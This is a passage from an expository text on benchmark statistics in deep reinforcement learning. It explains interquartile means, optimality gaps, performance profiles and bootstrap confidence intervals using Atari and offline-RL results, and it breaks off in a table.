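X's eight scores in order are 0, 0.1, 0.2, 0.9, 1.1, 1.3, 8 and 12. Without the lowest two and highest two, the average is (0.2 + 0.9 + 1.1 + 1.3) / 4 = 0.875. For Y, it is (0.7 + 0.8 + 1.0 + 1.2) / 4 = 0.925.

The optimality gap measures how far an agent falls short of a target score, usually 1, so a lower value is better:

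optimality gap = average of max(0, target − score) over all runs

A run that reaches the target adds nothing, however far it goes beyond it. X's gap is 0.35 and Y's is 0.225.

The probability of improvement compares the agents within each game. For each game, it takes every pair of runs, one from each agent, and finds the share of pairs that X wins, with a tie counting as half a win:

probability of improvement = (X's share on game 1 + … + X's share on game M) / M

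X wins none of the four pairs on game 1, one on game 2, and all four on games 3 and 4. The result is (0 + 0.25 + 1 + 1) / 4, or about 0.56. This measure doesn't depend on the size of a win, so an agent that is 1% better everywhere gets the same value as one that is twice as good everywhere.

| Summary | X | Y | Better agent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.95 | 1.10 | X |
| Median | 0.85 | 0.80 | X |
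| IQM | 0.875 | 0.925 | Y |
| Optimality gap (lower is better) | 0.35 | 0.225 | Y |
| Probability of improvement | 0.56 | 0.44 | X |

A performance profile shows why these summaries disagree. It is a curve that gives, for every threshold τ, the fraction of runs that score above it:

profile(τ) = (number of runs with a score above τ) / (M × N)

| Threshold τ | 0.1 | 0.5 | 1 | 2 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
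| X | 75% | 63% | 50% | 25% | 25% |
| Y | 100% | 75% | 38% | 13% | 0% |

Y has more runs above the low thresholds, and X has more above the high ones. If no score is negative, three of the summaries can be read as areas on this graph. The mean is the whole area under the curve. The optimality gap is the area above the curve between a score of zero and the target. The IQM is twice the area to the left of the curve between the heights of 25% and 75%.

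An agent whose profile is never below another's therefore can't rank lower on any of these three summaries. Statisticians call this stochastic dominance, and Agarwal and colleagues note that it is rare on large suites, where profiles often cross several times. When they cross, the order depends on which part of the curve a summary uses. The choice of target can matter too. With a target of 3 instead of 1, X's optimality gap is 1.80 and Y's is 1.90, so X is ahead.

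### Less noise than the median

Five runs on each of 57 games make 285 scores. The IQM drops the 71 highest and the 71 lowest, then averages the remaining 143. If all five runs on one game are among the 71 highest, the IQM is the same whether they score 10 or 1,000. Extreme scores at either end enter the average only if they make up more than a quarter of all scores, which would take about 15 games.

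An outlier game still has some effect, because its runs take up places in the top quarter and push other high scores into the middle half. That effect is limited, and it is small on a suite of 57 games.

The median is even harder for outliers to distort, but it uses much less of the data. With 57 games, it is the average score on a single game, and the other 56 only determine which game that is. Its value therefore depends heavily on luck in that game's five training runs. The IQM averages 143 runs, so luck in any one of them matters less. In tests on Atari 100k, Agarwal and colleagues found that the IQM needed far fewer runs than the median to detect a given improvement.

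The median is also insensitive to widespread failure. An agent's scores on its 28 weakest games out of 57 could all drop to zero without changing its median. Of the 143 scores the IQM averages, 69 would then be zeros.

Like other trimmed means, the IQM is less noisy than the ordinary mean when extreme scores are common, but noisier when scores follow a bell curve. Atari scores are much closer to the first case.

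The interquartile mean also depends on how researchers group the runs before trimming. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (2025) tests agents on modified versions of Atari games, and some games have more versions than others. It averages over the versions of each game before pooling the results, so that games with more versions don't contribute more scores.

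### Eight agents at 200 million frames

Agarwal and colleagues used these summaries to re-examine eight agents trained for the standard 200 million frames on 55 Atari games with sticky actions. Most had five runs per game. The agents were:

- DQN in its 2015 form, and DQN with the Adam optimiser.
- C51, which adds distributional learning to DQN.
- REM, which trains on random mixtures of several value estimates.
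- Rainbow, in Dopamine's version.
- IQN, a later distributional agent.
- M-IQN, a modified IQN, with three runs per game.
- DreamerV2, which learns a model of the game and practises inside it, with 11 runs per game.

The agents' ranking depended on the summary statistic, and the median, the IQM and the optimality gap each gave a different order. Agarwal and colleagues took the change under the optimality gap as a sign that newer agents had improved on average relative to people but seemed to do worse on games where agents are still below human level.

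The IQM was designed to keep a very high score on one game from inflating an agent's average, as happened with the means of DreamerV2 and M-IQN. Both agents had normalised scores above 50 on James Bond. A score of 50 on one of 55 games adds 0.91 to the mean, almost as much as reaching human level on all 55. In the IQM, such a score has the same effect as any other score in the top quarter.

IQN and Rainbow are the clearest case of crossing profiles. Rainbow has more runs above any threshold below 2, and IQN has more above any threshold of 2 or higher. Someone who wants an agent to reach human level on as many games as possible would therefore prefer Rainbow, while someone interested in scores far above human level would prefer IQN.

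A subset of difficult games may favour Rainbow and a subset of easy ones IQN, but the profiles can't establish this because they mix the games together. Suppose one agent scores 0.5 on the first of two games and 2 on the second, while another agent does the reverse. Their profiles, means, medians, IQMs and optimality gaps are all identical, yet each agent wins one of the games. To predict whether the ranking would reverse on a subset, we need the difference between the agents' scores on each game.

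Some of the changes in ranking may also be noise. C51's results overlapped a good deal with those of DQN with Adam, although researchers had considered C51 substantially better than DQN. M-IQN's published advantage over Rainbow in median score was small compared with the uncertainty from run to run.

### The IQM can drop different games for each agent

The IQM sorts each agent's scores separately, so a game it leaves out for one agent may count for the other. This happens with the five games from the previous section, where each agent has one score per game, so the IQM drops each agent's highest and lowest scores.

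| Game | DQN | Rainbow |
|---|---|---|
| Bowling | 0.20 | 0.05 |
| Phoenix | 1.19 | 16.63 (dropped) |
| Robotank | 6.34 (dropped) | 6.08 |
| Tennis | 2.32 | 1.53 |
| Venture | 0.14 (dropped) | 0.00 (dropped) |
| **IQM** | 1.24 | 2.55 |

The interquartile mean (IQM) drops Rainbow's score at Phoenix, but Rainbow still wins easily. Its 6.08 at Robotank now counts, while the IQM drops DQN's better score of 6.34 on the same game. With Phoenix left out of the set, DQN leads by 1.26 to 0.79. Adding Phoenix therefore reverses the winner under the IQM, as it does under the mean, even though Rainbow's score there never enters the average. The effect is so large because each game is a fifth of the set.

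With the IQM, unlike with the mean, an agent can also beat another on each of two sets of games but lose when the sets are combined. In the next example, this happens to Agent A on two sets of four games. The scores are invented, and each agent has one run per game.

| Games | A's scores | B's scores | IQM, A | IQM, B | Mean, A | Mean, B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First set | 0, 3, 3, 3 | 2, 2, 2, 9 | 3 | 2 | 2.25 | 3.75 |
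| Second set | 0, 11, 11, 11 | 10, 10, 10, 20 | 11 | 10 | 8.25 | 12.50 |
| All eight | both sets | both sets | 5 | 7.75 | 5.25 | 8.13 |

On each set, the IQM drops A's zero, which is its worst result, and B's highest score, which is its best. A then leads by one point. On all eight games, it drops two scores from each end instead of one:

- A's scores are 0, 0, 3, 3, 3, 11, 11 and 11. The middle four are 3, 3, 3 and 11, and their average is 5.
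- B's scores are 2, 2, 2, 9, 10, 10, 10 and 20. The middle four are 2, 9, 10 and 10, and their average is 7.75.

B's 9 was the highest score in the first set, so the IQM dropped it there. In the combined list, it is in the middle and counts. Two of A's three 11s fall in the top quarter of that list, so the IQM drops them.

An agent with a higher mean on both sets must also have a higher mean over all eight games, because the overall mean is the average of the two set means. The same is true of the optimality gap and the probability of improvement, since each of them averages one number per game. The median, like the IQM, can reverse the ranking. Here, A's median is higher than its rival's on each set (3 to 2 and 11 to 10) but lower over all eight games (3 to 9.5).

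Suppose one agent leads on a subset of games and another leads on the full suite. If the comparison uses means, the second agent must be ahead on the remaining games, but if it uses IQMs, the first agent may be ahead on those too. Likewise, leading on the IQM within every category of game doesn't guarantee a lead on the whole suite.

The example depends on two sets with very different score levels and scores chosen to fall just inside or outside the cut-offs. Atari scores do vary that much between games, but the example shows only that such a reversal is possible, not that it is common.

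### Failures the IQM leaves out

A low score can be a real result that users of an agent need to know about. For this reason, Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, object to using the IQM on repeated runs of a single task. They found that DQN failed rarely but catastrophically in nearly every environment they tested. In Lunar Lander, where the agent must land a spacecraft, some agents flew off and collected huge penalties until the episode was cut short. In Cliff World, some got stuck in a corner in every episode, and a few learned to jump off the cliff immediately.

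In a third environment, PuddleWorld, about 5% of DQN's runs did very badly. The IQM drops the worst 25% of runs, so it would be almost the same if those runs had gone well. Patterson and colleagues argue that leaving them out ignores the algorithm's shortcomings rather than giving a clearer picture of it. *Stackelberg Coupling of Online Representation Learning and Reinforcement Learning* (2025) still follows the practice they warn about, plotting the IQM over runs at each point of its learning curves for individual environments.

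Patterson and colleagues nevertheless think the IQM makes sense across a collection of environments, where very easy games such as Pong and very hard ones such as Montezuma's Revenge can skew a comparison. The IQM's designers told them that this was its intended use.

The invented scores for X and Y support this reply up to a point. X's first run on game 2 scored 0.1 and its second 0.9, so the first looks like a failure. The IQM drops the 0.1, but the failure still lowers X's IQM because it takes a place in the bottom quarter and pushes the score of 0.2 into the middle half. If both runs had scored 0.9, X's IQM would be 1.05 instead of 0.875, and X would be ahead of Y. Pooling the games therefore preserves a penalty for failure on games of medium difficulty, but not on the hardest games, where even good runs fall in the bottom quarter.

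Yang, Mustafin and colleagues (2026) ran into this problem in *SUN* with a method for exploring unfamiliar environments. They compared several versions of it with two earlier methods, AdaGoal and DISCOVER, using 20 runs in each of 13 environments. The score is the share of the environment that the agent had visited, averaged over training. The table gives their published IQMs, with medians and means calculated from their results for each environment.

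| Method | IQM | Median | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| SUN, main version | 0.860 | 0.870 | 0.80 |
| SUN, additive | 0.841 | 0.825 | 0.77 |
| SUN, per-step | 0.835 | 0.826 | 0.78 |
| SUN, episodic | 0.825 | 0.849 | 0.75 |
| AdaGoal | 0.787 | 0.858 | 0.71 |
| DISCOVER | 0.742 | 0.784 | 0.70 |

The additive version is second by IQM and fifth by median. Yang and colleagues explain that some of its runs collapsed on the two hardest mazes. The additive version averaged 0.09 on one of them, AntMaze-H, compared with 0.32 for the main version. Even the main version's lowest scores are on AntMaze-H, so a collapse there makes little or no difference to the IQM.

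Yang and colleagues defend the IQM because it describes typical performance without being determined by extreme scores at either end. Other evidence in the paper supports them. A run of the additive version beats a run of AdaGoal in the same environment 73% of the time, although AdaGoal has the higher median. The additive version's low median comes largely from one maze, PointMaze-H. If its average there had stayed above the middle of the list, its median would have been 0.869, enough for second place. Still, the IQMs alone don't show that this version can fail badly on difficult mazes.

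### Whole games in the dropped quarters

In their 2025 paper *Performance Asymmetry in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Lim, Sha and colleagues make the broader criticism that the interquartile mean removes entire tasks rather than statistical anomalies. For each of the 26 games in Atari 100k, they averaged the normalised scores of four agents that learn a model of the game. They then split the games into 13 with an average of at least 0.75 and 13 with a lower average.

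The averages range from 6.35 at Boxing to 0.014 at Seaquest. Their mean is 1.10, slightly above human level. If we drop the six highest and the six lowest, the mean of the other 14 is 0.65. The six lowest games are Seaquest, Private Eye, Alien, Amidar, Chopper Command and Asterix. An agent could double its score on all six without changing that 14-game mean, because the doubled scores would still be below its score on the next game, Ms. Pac-Man. The ordinary mean would rise by only 0.015.

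A later agent, DIAMOND, had the best overall mean, 1.46, and came first on almost all the usual summaries. But on the 13 harder games, half of the set, it had the worst mean of the agents compared. Its mean on the easier games was 21 times as high.

Because the IQM discards the highest quarter of scores, it can leave out the task on which a method does best. In *Temporal-Difference Learning Using Distributed Error Signals*, Guan, Verch and colleagues (2024) tested a learning method inspired by dopamine signals in the brain. On five tasks with simulated bodies, it had a better mean and median than SAC, a standard agent for such tasks, but a slightly worse IQM. They attribute this to the IQM excluding Hopper, a harder task on which their method does especially well. With five tasks, each task supplies only a fifth of the scores, so the discarded quarter can include every run on the best one.

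Whether that is unfair to the method depends on why its score on Hopper was so high. Guan and colleagues had no human scores for these tasks and normalised by the results of baseline agents. If the baseline did poorly on Hopper, even a modest improvement would look very large, and trimming should remove this sort of distortion. But the new method's advantage may also be real on Hopper and matter most there. The IQM drops the scores in either case, and only the results for each task can help distinguish a real advantage from a weak baseline.

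### Summaries for what the IQM omits

Researchers can separately report the runs that the interquartile mean leaves out. Agarwal and colleagues suggest the mean of the lowest quarter of runs for measuring progress on the hardest games. This is 0.05 for the invented agent X and 0.35 for Y, a much larger difference than between their IQMs. They also suggest the fraction of runs above human level, on which X scores higher, with 50% to Y's 38%.

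Lim and colleagues instead propose a single score that falls sharply when an agent does badly on either half of the suite. If E is an agent's mean on the easier games and H its mean on the harder ones,

Sym-HNS = 2 × E × H / (E + H)

The harmonic mean combines an agent's scores on the easier and harder halves of the games. An agent that scores 11 on the easier half and 0.1 on the harder half gets 0.20, while one that scores 10 and 0.2 gets 0.39. The first agent ranks higher by the ordinary mean, 5.55 to 5.10.

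The new score also has weaknesses. It uses an ordinary mean within each half, so one outlier game can still dominate that half's average. The split also depends on which four earlier agents were used to divide the games, and a different four might have put some games in the other half. Lim and colleagues introduced the score together with a new agent, JEDI, which ranked first on it. Choosing a summary after seeing the results carries the same risk as choosing the games that way, though this doesn't make the score wrong.

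A performance profile keeps the scores that the IQM drops, but they can be hard to see. On an axis that runs from 0 to 8, all the differences below human level fall in the first eighth of the graph, and Lim and colleagues complain that this draws attention to the high scores. Agarwal and colleagues also plot a version that stretches the axis where most of the runs lie, which makes the low scores easier to compare, but the areas under the curve then no longer correspond to the mean or the IQM.

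## What uncertainty does a stratified bootstrap interval measure?

An aggregate score is calculated from a limited number of training runs, and new runs would give a different score. Papers often express this uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval. If researchers repeated the experiment many times and calculated an interval each time, about 95% of the intervals should contain the true score, the score that unlimited runs would give. The percentage that actually contain it is the interval's coverage. Agarwal and colleagues recommend calculating these intervals with a stratified bootstrap, which reuses the observed runs to simulate new ones.

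### Redrawing the runs

The procedure starts from a table of normalised scores, with N runs on each of M games:

1. For each game separately, draw N scores at random from the N observed scores. Draw with replacement, so that the same run can come up more than once.
2. Calculate the aggregate score from the redrawn table.
3. Repeat steps 1 and 2 many times and keep every aggregate score.
4. Sort these scores. Their 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles are the ends of the 95% interval.

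"Stratified" means that we draw runs separately within each game, so every redrawn table has N runs of every game. The next table shows one redraw for an invented agent A with three runs on each of four games.

| Game | Observed runs | One redraw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1, 0.2, 0.6 | 0.2, 0.6, 0.6 |
| 2 | 0.4, 0.5, 0.9 | 0.4, 0.4, 0.9 |
| 3 | 0.8, 1.0, 1.2 | 1.0, 1.2, 1.2 |
| 4 | 2.0, 2.5, 3.0 | 2.0, 2.0, 3.0 |
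| **Mean** | 1.100 | 1.125 |
| **IQM** | 0.833 | 0.917 |

At game 2, the run that scored 0.4 came up twice and the run that scored 0.5 didn't come up at all. Each game has 27 equally likely redraws, so the whole table has 27⁴, or 531,441. The middle 95% of the redrawn tables' means lie between about 0.95 and 1.25, which is the interval for A's mean.

In practice, a computer samples the possible redraws at random. *Reinforcement Learning with Discrete Diffusion Policies for Combinatorial Action Spaces* (2025) uses 50,000 redraws for Atari results with three runs per game. More redraws make the percentiles more precise, but only more training runs add information about the agent. With just one run per game, as in the original Rainbow results, every redraw is identical and the interval has no width.

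### Why overlapping intervals don't settle a comparison

Suppose agent B scores exactly 0.25 higher than agent A in every run. B's mean is 1.35, with an interval from about 1.20 to 1.50, and A's interval ends at 1.25. This overlap alone doesn't show that the two agents could be equally good, because A's runs would have to be low by chance and B's high by chance at the same time, which is less likely than either one alone.

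The remedy is to calculate an interval for the difference. Each repetition redraws both agents' runs, calculates both aggregate scores and subtracts one from the other. The percentiles of these differences give B's lead an interval of about 0.04 to 0.46, which excludes zero.

If two agents' means have the same standard error e (the standard deviation of the mean over repeated experiments), their separate 95% intervals overlap until the lead exceeds 3.92e. The 95% interval for the difference excludes zero once the lead exceeds 2.77e, because the standard error of a difference between two independent means is √2 × e. A plot of separate intervals therefore makes a lead between 2.77e and 3.92e look inconclusive, although the data favour one agent.

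Patterson and colleagues make the same point about learning curves. They compared DQN with another agent, EQRC, on Mountain Car, a task in which an underpowered car must climb a hill. The two curves looked nearly indistinguishable early in training, and plotting the difference between them made the comparison clearer.

They also suggest pairing runs that share a random seed, the number that starts a program's random number generator, so that luck common to both agents cancels out. This is unlikely to help much on Atari, where a seed doesn't reliably reproduce even one agent's luck, let alone give two different agents the same luck. When Agarwal and colleagues trained the same agent twice with the same 100 seeds, the two sets of scores were only weakly correlated, because calculations on graphics processors aren't exactly repeatable.

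Comparing many agents also increases the chance of finding a false difference. Eight agents form 28 pairs, and if all eight were equally good, an average of 1.4 of the 95% intervals for their differences would exclude zero by chance. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), an overview of the field, recommends correcting for this. The Bonferroni correction, for example, divides the 5% error rate by the number of comparisons, so with 28 comparisons each 95% interval becomes a much wider 99.8% interval.

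### How many runs Atari 100k needs

Agarwal and colleagues trained five agents 100 times on each of the 26 games in Atari 100k to measure how much luck in training affects published comparisons. Most earlier papers had used three or five runs per game. Two of the agents, DER and OTR, are versions of Rainbow tuned for short training. The other three, DrQ, CURL and SPR, also build on Rainbow. The study also included a second version of DrQ with standard settings, called DrQ(ε), and another 100 runs per game for DER. In total, it took 18,200 runs and between 2,400 and 3,600 days of processor time.

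They then drew smaller sets from the 100 runs to see what median a paper with, say, five runs might have reported. The medians varied so much that DER may be better than OTR, even though OTR's published median was higher. They estimated that a reliable median takes 50 to 100 runs, more than the 20 or 30 that many researchers believed were enough.

Another experiment compared SPR with a copy of itself whose scores the team had raised by a fixed percentage. With medians, establishing a 25% improvement took 25 runs, and establishing a 10% improvement took 100. When the team didn't raise the scores, two sets of 100 runs could still differ by 20%.

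The median is also biased when there are few runs, because noise in the game averages changes which games end up in the middle. SPR's expected median differed by 0.03 between five runs and 100, which is more than a third of its 0.08 lead over DrQ(ε). The interquartile mean (IQM) was much less biased. Between three and 100 runs, SPR's expected IQM changed by only 0.006, compared with 0.05 for its median.

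With few runs, an interval for the difference between two agents often includes zero even when one is better. SPR's lead over DER was not statistically significant with 5 to 15 runs, but more runs confirmed it. For the same reason, the overlap between the intervals for C51 and DQN with Adam in the 200-million-frame results doesn't show that the two are equally good.

### When the intervals are too narrow

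A 95% interval is useful only if it contains the true value about 95% of the time. Agarwal and colleagues checked this for DER, treating the result from all 200 runs per game as the true value. They drew 10,000 smaller sets of runs, calculated an interval from each and counted how many contained the true value. Percentile intervals for the median and the IQM worked well from about 10 runs per game, but were too narrow with three. The percentile method also did better than three other bootstrap methods, including one that statisticians usually consider more accurate.

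Part of the reason is that redrawing from a small set of runs underestimates how much new runs would vary. With N runs, the variance of the redrawn means is on average (N − 1)/N of what it should be. With three runs, the interval has about 82% of its proper width (the square root of 2/3), so a nominal 95% interval contains the true mean about 89% of the time if the means follow a bell curve. With ten runs, the interval has 95% of its proper width and the coverage is about 94%.

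Intervals for single games are much worse. With three runs, the lowest score is drawn all three times in 1 redraw out of 27, or 3.7%, which is more than the 2.5% that the 95% interval cuts off at each end. The interval therefore runs from the lowest score to the highest. If scores are equally likely to fall above and below the true mean, all three fall on the same side a quarter of the time, so the interval misses the mean that often.

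For DER, intervals for single games needed at least 20 to 30 runs to get close to 95% coverage, whereas those for aggregate scores needed 5 to 10. In a set of 26 games, runs happen to agree closely on some games and disagree on others, so errors in the estimated spread partly cancel out, which can't happen with a single game. *CRAX* (2026) reports that, on two of eight simulated tasks, the interval from three runs was narrower than the one from 20 because the first few runs happened to agree.

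Jordan, White and colleagues (2024), in *Position*, were much less favourable about percentile bootstrap intervals, concluding that researchers shouldn't rely on them with fewer than 100 runs per algorithm and environment. They tested eight algorithms on 14 small environments, such as mazes and the task of balancing a pole on a cart. These environments run so quickly that the team could run each algorithm about 334,000 times in each one and treat the results as the truth. They then drew 1,000 sets of runs at each of several sizes, from 10 to 1,000 runs, and checked whether the intervals contained the true value. When all environments had equal weight, intervals from small sets missed it too often. The paper gives both 50 and 100 as the number of runs needed for reliable intervals.

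Several differences between the two studies help explain the gap:

- **Number of intervals.** Agarwal and colleagues checked one agent at a time, and only DER. Jordan and colleagues counted a failure if any of the eight algorithms' intervals missed its true score. Eight independent intervals with 95% coverage would all be right only 66% of the time.
- **Normalisation.** Human-normalised scores use fixed reference values. In the 2024 study, each score was relative to the average performance of the other algorithms, which is itself uncertain when there are few runs. An error in one algorithm's average therefore affects the scores of all the others.
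- **Number of tasks.** Ten runs per task make 260 scores on Atari 100k but only 140 on the 14 small environments, so errors have less chance to cancel out.
- **Rare results.** If an agent fails on a game once in 1,000 runs, there is an 82% chance that 200 runs contain no such failure. Atari's "true" score would then leave it out as well. Among 334,000 executions, there would be several hundred.

Jordan and colleagues corrected for checking several intervals at once by dividing the permitted 5% error by 112 (eight algorithms times 14 environments), which makes each one nominally a 99.96% interval. But a bootstrap resample can contain only scores from the original runs, so a stricter confidence level doesn't help if those runs happened not to include a rare failure.

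In PuddleWorld, about 5% of DQN's runs go very badly, so ten runs have a 60% chance of including no bad run. In an example from Patterson and colleagues, all ten runs went well, and the percentile bootstrap interval did not contain the true mean. About 20 runs were enough to correct this.

The DER results are more relevant to a comparison of two agents on Atari 100k because they come from the same games and the same kind of scores. However, they cover only one agent, and an agent that fails more often might need more runs. For a ranking of many agents, the stricter test is more relevant because it comes closer to showing whether the whole order is right. The usual three runs per game are too few by either standard.

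Reliable intervals can also be too wide to distinguish between the agents. With 100 runs and equal weights, the intervals in the 2024 study were still about 0.15 wide on average, for scores that generally lie between 0 and 1. When no algorithm was clearly best, finding the top one could take hundreds or thousands of runs.

### The games stay fixed

A stratified bootstrap estimates how much the aggregate score would change if researchers retrained the agent on the same games. Because every redrawn table contains those games, even an interval with perfect coverage leaves out the uncertainty from choosing them. Castro plotted intervals of this kind for DQN and Rainbow. Two subsets of games can have opposite winners even when the interval for the difference between the agents' scores excludes zero on both.

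Papers don't always state this limit. *When Do Options Help?* (2026), which uses up to 350 runs per condition, states that "every reported interval reflects training-seed variability alone".

To see how much the choice of games can matter, consider the lead of one agent over another in mean score. Suppose that each agent's score on a game has a standard deviation of s from run to run. The average of N runs then has a variance of s²/N. Subtracting one agent's average from the other's adds their variances, which gives 2s²/N for each game. Averaging over M games divides this by M:

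variance from the runs = 2s² / (MN)

If the games are fixed, this is the only source of variation. Now suppose instead that the M games are independent draws from a large population of games. The true per-game differences, without any luck in training, vary across this population with a standard deviation of t. Their average over M games has a variance of t²/M, and the two parts add up:

variance of the mean lead = t² / M + 2s² / (MN)

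More games reduce both parts, but more runs reduce only the second. The standard error of the lead is the square root of their sum. With t = 1.0, s = 0.5 and 26 games, the standard error changes with the number of runs as follows.

| Runs per game | Standard error, games fixed | Standard error, games sampled |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.14 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 0.04 | 0.20 |
| 100 | 0.01 | 0.20 |
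| Unlimited | 0 | 0.20 |

Suppose one agent leads another by 0.3 on 26 games, with five runs per game. If the games are treated as fixed, the 95% interval for the lead is 0.18 to 0.42, so the same agent would very probably lead again if both were retrained. If the games are treated as a sample from a population, the interval is −0.10 to 0.70. This interval includes zero, so there is some doubt about which agent is better across the population, and retraining on the same 26 games would not remove it.

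The formula also affects how best to use limited computation. With a total of 130 runs per agent, five runs on each of 26 games give a standard error of 0.21 if the games are sampled, while two runs on each of 65 games give 0.14. If the games are fixed, both plans give 0.06 because only the total number of runs matters.

*Benchmarking Real-World Robotic Manipulation through Stochastic Challenges* (2026) derives the same kind of formula for robot tests. One part comes from differences in difficulty between randomly generated test configurations, and the other from luck in repeated trials. Repeating the trials shrinks only the second part.

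Some published intervals mix variation between runs with variation between games. *Hyperspherical Normalization for Scalable Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes its intervals as bootstrap intervals, but for single tasks it calculates them as the mean plus or minus 1.96σ/√n, where σ is the standard deviation of the n runs. For aggregate scores, it pools the runs from all tasks. If the same formula is applied to the pooled scores, differences between tasks increase σ, but every run counts as if it came from a new task. For example, suppose an agent's true scores have a standard deviation of 1.0 between games, and its runs on each game have a standard deviation of 0.5. With five runs on each of 26 games, the pooled formula gives a standard error of 0.10. The correct standard error is 0.04 if the games are fixed and 0.20 if they are sampled, so the pooled interval is too wide in the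 first case and too narrow in the second.

The share of the variation due to tasks depends on the agents and the tasks. In *Revisiting Critic Estimation in Soft Actor-Critic Algorithms* (2026), differences between continuous-control tasks accounted for about 75% of the variation in scores for one group of methods and 24–45% for another. These figures describe variation in each method's scores rather than in the difference between two methods, so they can't be used as t in the formula. A hard task may lower both methods' scores equally and leave the difference unchanged.

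### Redrawing the games

A task bootstrap includes uncertainty from the choice of games by redrawing the games. It draws M games with replacement from the original M, so some games can appear more than once and others can drop out. In the invented example, one redraw might contain games 1 and 2 once each and game 4 twice, giving agent A a mean of (0.3 + 0.6 + 2.5 + 2.5) / 4 = 1.475. About 32% of redraws leave out game 4, on which A scores highest. The standard deviation of A's redrawn means is 0.42, compared with 0.08 when only the runs are redrawn.

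In an appendix, Agarwal and colleagues use a task bootstrap, which lets them add two agents with very few runs, MuZero with one per game and Muesli with two. On 55 Atari games, the intervals for all the agents were much wider than those from redrawing runs alone. They attribute this to large differences in performance between games, such as those where exploration is easy and those where it is hard.

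Each of these wide intervals describes a single agent, so they do not show that the agents' order would change with the games. For example, agent B always scores 0.25 more than A, so it leads by exactly that much on every possible set of games, even though a task bootstrap gives both agents wide intervals that overlap almost completely. Testing whether the order is stable requires using the same redrawn games for both agents in each repetition and recording the difference between their scores.

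This works even with a single run per game. The observed per-game differences already contain the luck of the runs, so their variance is about t² + 2s²/N, and dividing it by M gives the full formula. (Redrawing the runs as well counts their luck roughly twice. In the example with 26 games and five runs, this raises the standard error only from 0.206 to 0.213.)

The published no-op scores therefore give a rough answer for DQN and Rainbow. Rainbow's mean lead across the 54 games is 5.33, and the per-game differences have a standard deviation of 11.7. The standard error is 11.7/√54, or about 1.6, so the 95% interval runs from about 2.2 to 8.5. The differences are too skewed for these limits to be exact, but Rainbow would very probably also have the higher mean on another 54 games of the same kind. The interval does not apply to smaller sets of games.

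*How Much, Then Where* (2026) compares two ways of training language-model agents using a bootstrap that redraws the three training runs and then the test items within each run. Each trained model attempts all the items, so chance variation in its training affects all its results. All three intervals for the difference between the methods exclude zero, but redrawing three runs can produce only ten different combinations, and the paper warns that the coverage is approximate.

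### What are the Atari games a sample of?

The calculation with sampled games assumes that the games are a random sample from a population. This was largely true for the first Atari test set. Bellemare and colleagues started from the 381 Atari 2600 games listed on Wikipedia in July 2012. They kept the 123 that had their own Wikipedia page and a single-player mode, ran in the emulator, and were neither adult-themed nor prototypes. They then drew 50 of these at random for testing.

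The uncertainty of a result depends on which games it is meant to describe. Results on those 50 games support conclusions about the 123. As with random subsets of a suite, the standard error from the games is then multiplied by √(1 − 50/123), or 0.77. If the results are meant to describe only the 50 games, the factor is zero, as it is when the games are treated as fixed.

Later sets don't have such a clear origin. The standard suite of 57 games grew out of the 49 in the 2015 DQN paper, which weren't a random sample. The suite also doesn't include every game from the 2013 sample; Journey Escape, for example, is missing.

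The 26 games of Atari 100k are even further from a random sample. In *Model-Based Reinforcement Learning for Atari*, Kaiser, Babaeizadeh and colleagues (2019) chose games on which either Rainbow or their own agent, SimPLe, did better than random play after 100,000 steps. This makes sense for a test of fast learning, but it leaves out games that only a later agent might learn quickly. Such an agent could look less impressive on these 26 games than on a random selection.

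The games also aren't independent. Alien and Ms. Pac-Man, for example, are near-duplicates. At the extreme, if the 26 games were 13 such pairs, the standard error from the choice of games would be 1.0/√13, or 0.28, instead of 0.20. An ordinary task bootstrap would underestimate this error because it treats each game as a separate draw. It also can't account for kinds of games missing from the suite.

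Conclusions about reinforcement learning in general are even harder to justify. Patterson and colleagues compare them to predictions about all environments from a few samples of a biased distribution, and give Atari as an example. The robot benchmark better supports general conclusions because its configurations are randomly generated from a clear population, but that population includes only the kinds of configuration the generator can produce.

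Agarwal and colleagues interpret the task bootstrap in two ways. It can estimate performance on a larger, unknown population of tasks, assuming the tested tasks are a random sample from it. It can also measure how sensitive the aggregate score is to individual tasks, which requires no such assumption. The second interpretation is easier to defend for the standard Atari games. If the order of two agents often reverses when resampling leaves out some games and repeats others, their ranking depends heavily on which games are in the suite.

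## How often does a different set of tasks give a different winner?

One way to measure how often the winner changes is to rank the algorithms on many random subsets of a suite's tasks. In *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs*, researchers from the University of Washington and Microsoft did this in 2026 for ten algorithms. The overall winner lost first place in about a quarter of the subsets with ten tasks and about a tenth of those with 25. All ten algorithms learn offline, which means they train only on a fixed collection of recorded behaviour.

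### Random subsets of 57 datasets

The team trained 162,864 policies, the rules by which agents pick their actions, on 114 datasets. The training took nearly a million hours on graphics processors. Half of the datasets come from Atari games. The subset experiment used the other 57, in which the agent controls a simulated body or robot. Each dataset contains recordings of one task, such as making a one-legged robot hop forwards. The recorded behaviour comes from people, scripted controllers or other trained agents. On the normalised scale, random actions score 0 and the recordings average 1.

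For nearly every combination of algorithm and dataset, the team tried about 200 hyperparameter settings and averaged the scores of the best quarter. They ranked the algorithms by interquartile mean (IQM) and by optimality gap. ACT, which predicts short sequences of actions instead of one action at a time, came first on both measures over all 57 datasets.

Next, they drew 2,000 random subsets at each of four sizes, from 10 to 20 datasets, and counted the subsets in which a different algorithm came first on both summaries. The figure for 25 datasets is approximate.

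| Datasets in the subset | Subsets with a different winner |
|---|---|
| 10 | 24.7% |
| 12 | 23.8% |
| 15 | 20.8% |
| 20 | 15.5% |
| 25 | about 10% |

These rates count a subset only when both summaries give a new winner, so a researcher who reports just one summary could see a different winner more often. The smaller subsets are also realistic in size, since the original paper on Decision Transformer (DT), one of the ten algorithms, used 12 datasets of this kind.

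The search for favourable subsets mentioned earlier covered these 8,000 subsets and found some where ACT came clearly first, some where DT did, and some where BCQ did. DT treats a recording as a sequence to continue towards a target score, and BCQ keeps its actions close to those in the recordings. The example subsets favouring ACT, DT and BCQ contain 12, 10 and 12 datasets respectively.

The results for each collection of datasets help explain these reversals. The last two columns give IQMs.

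| Collection | Datasets | First by IQM | ACT | BCQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze (four-legged robot in a maze) | 6 | ACT | 0.878 | 0.499 |
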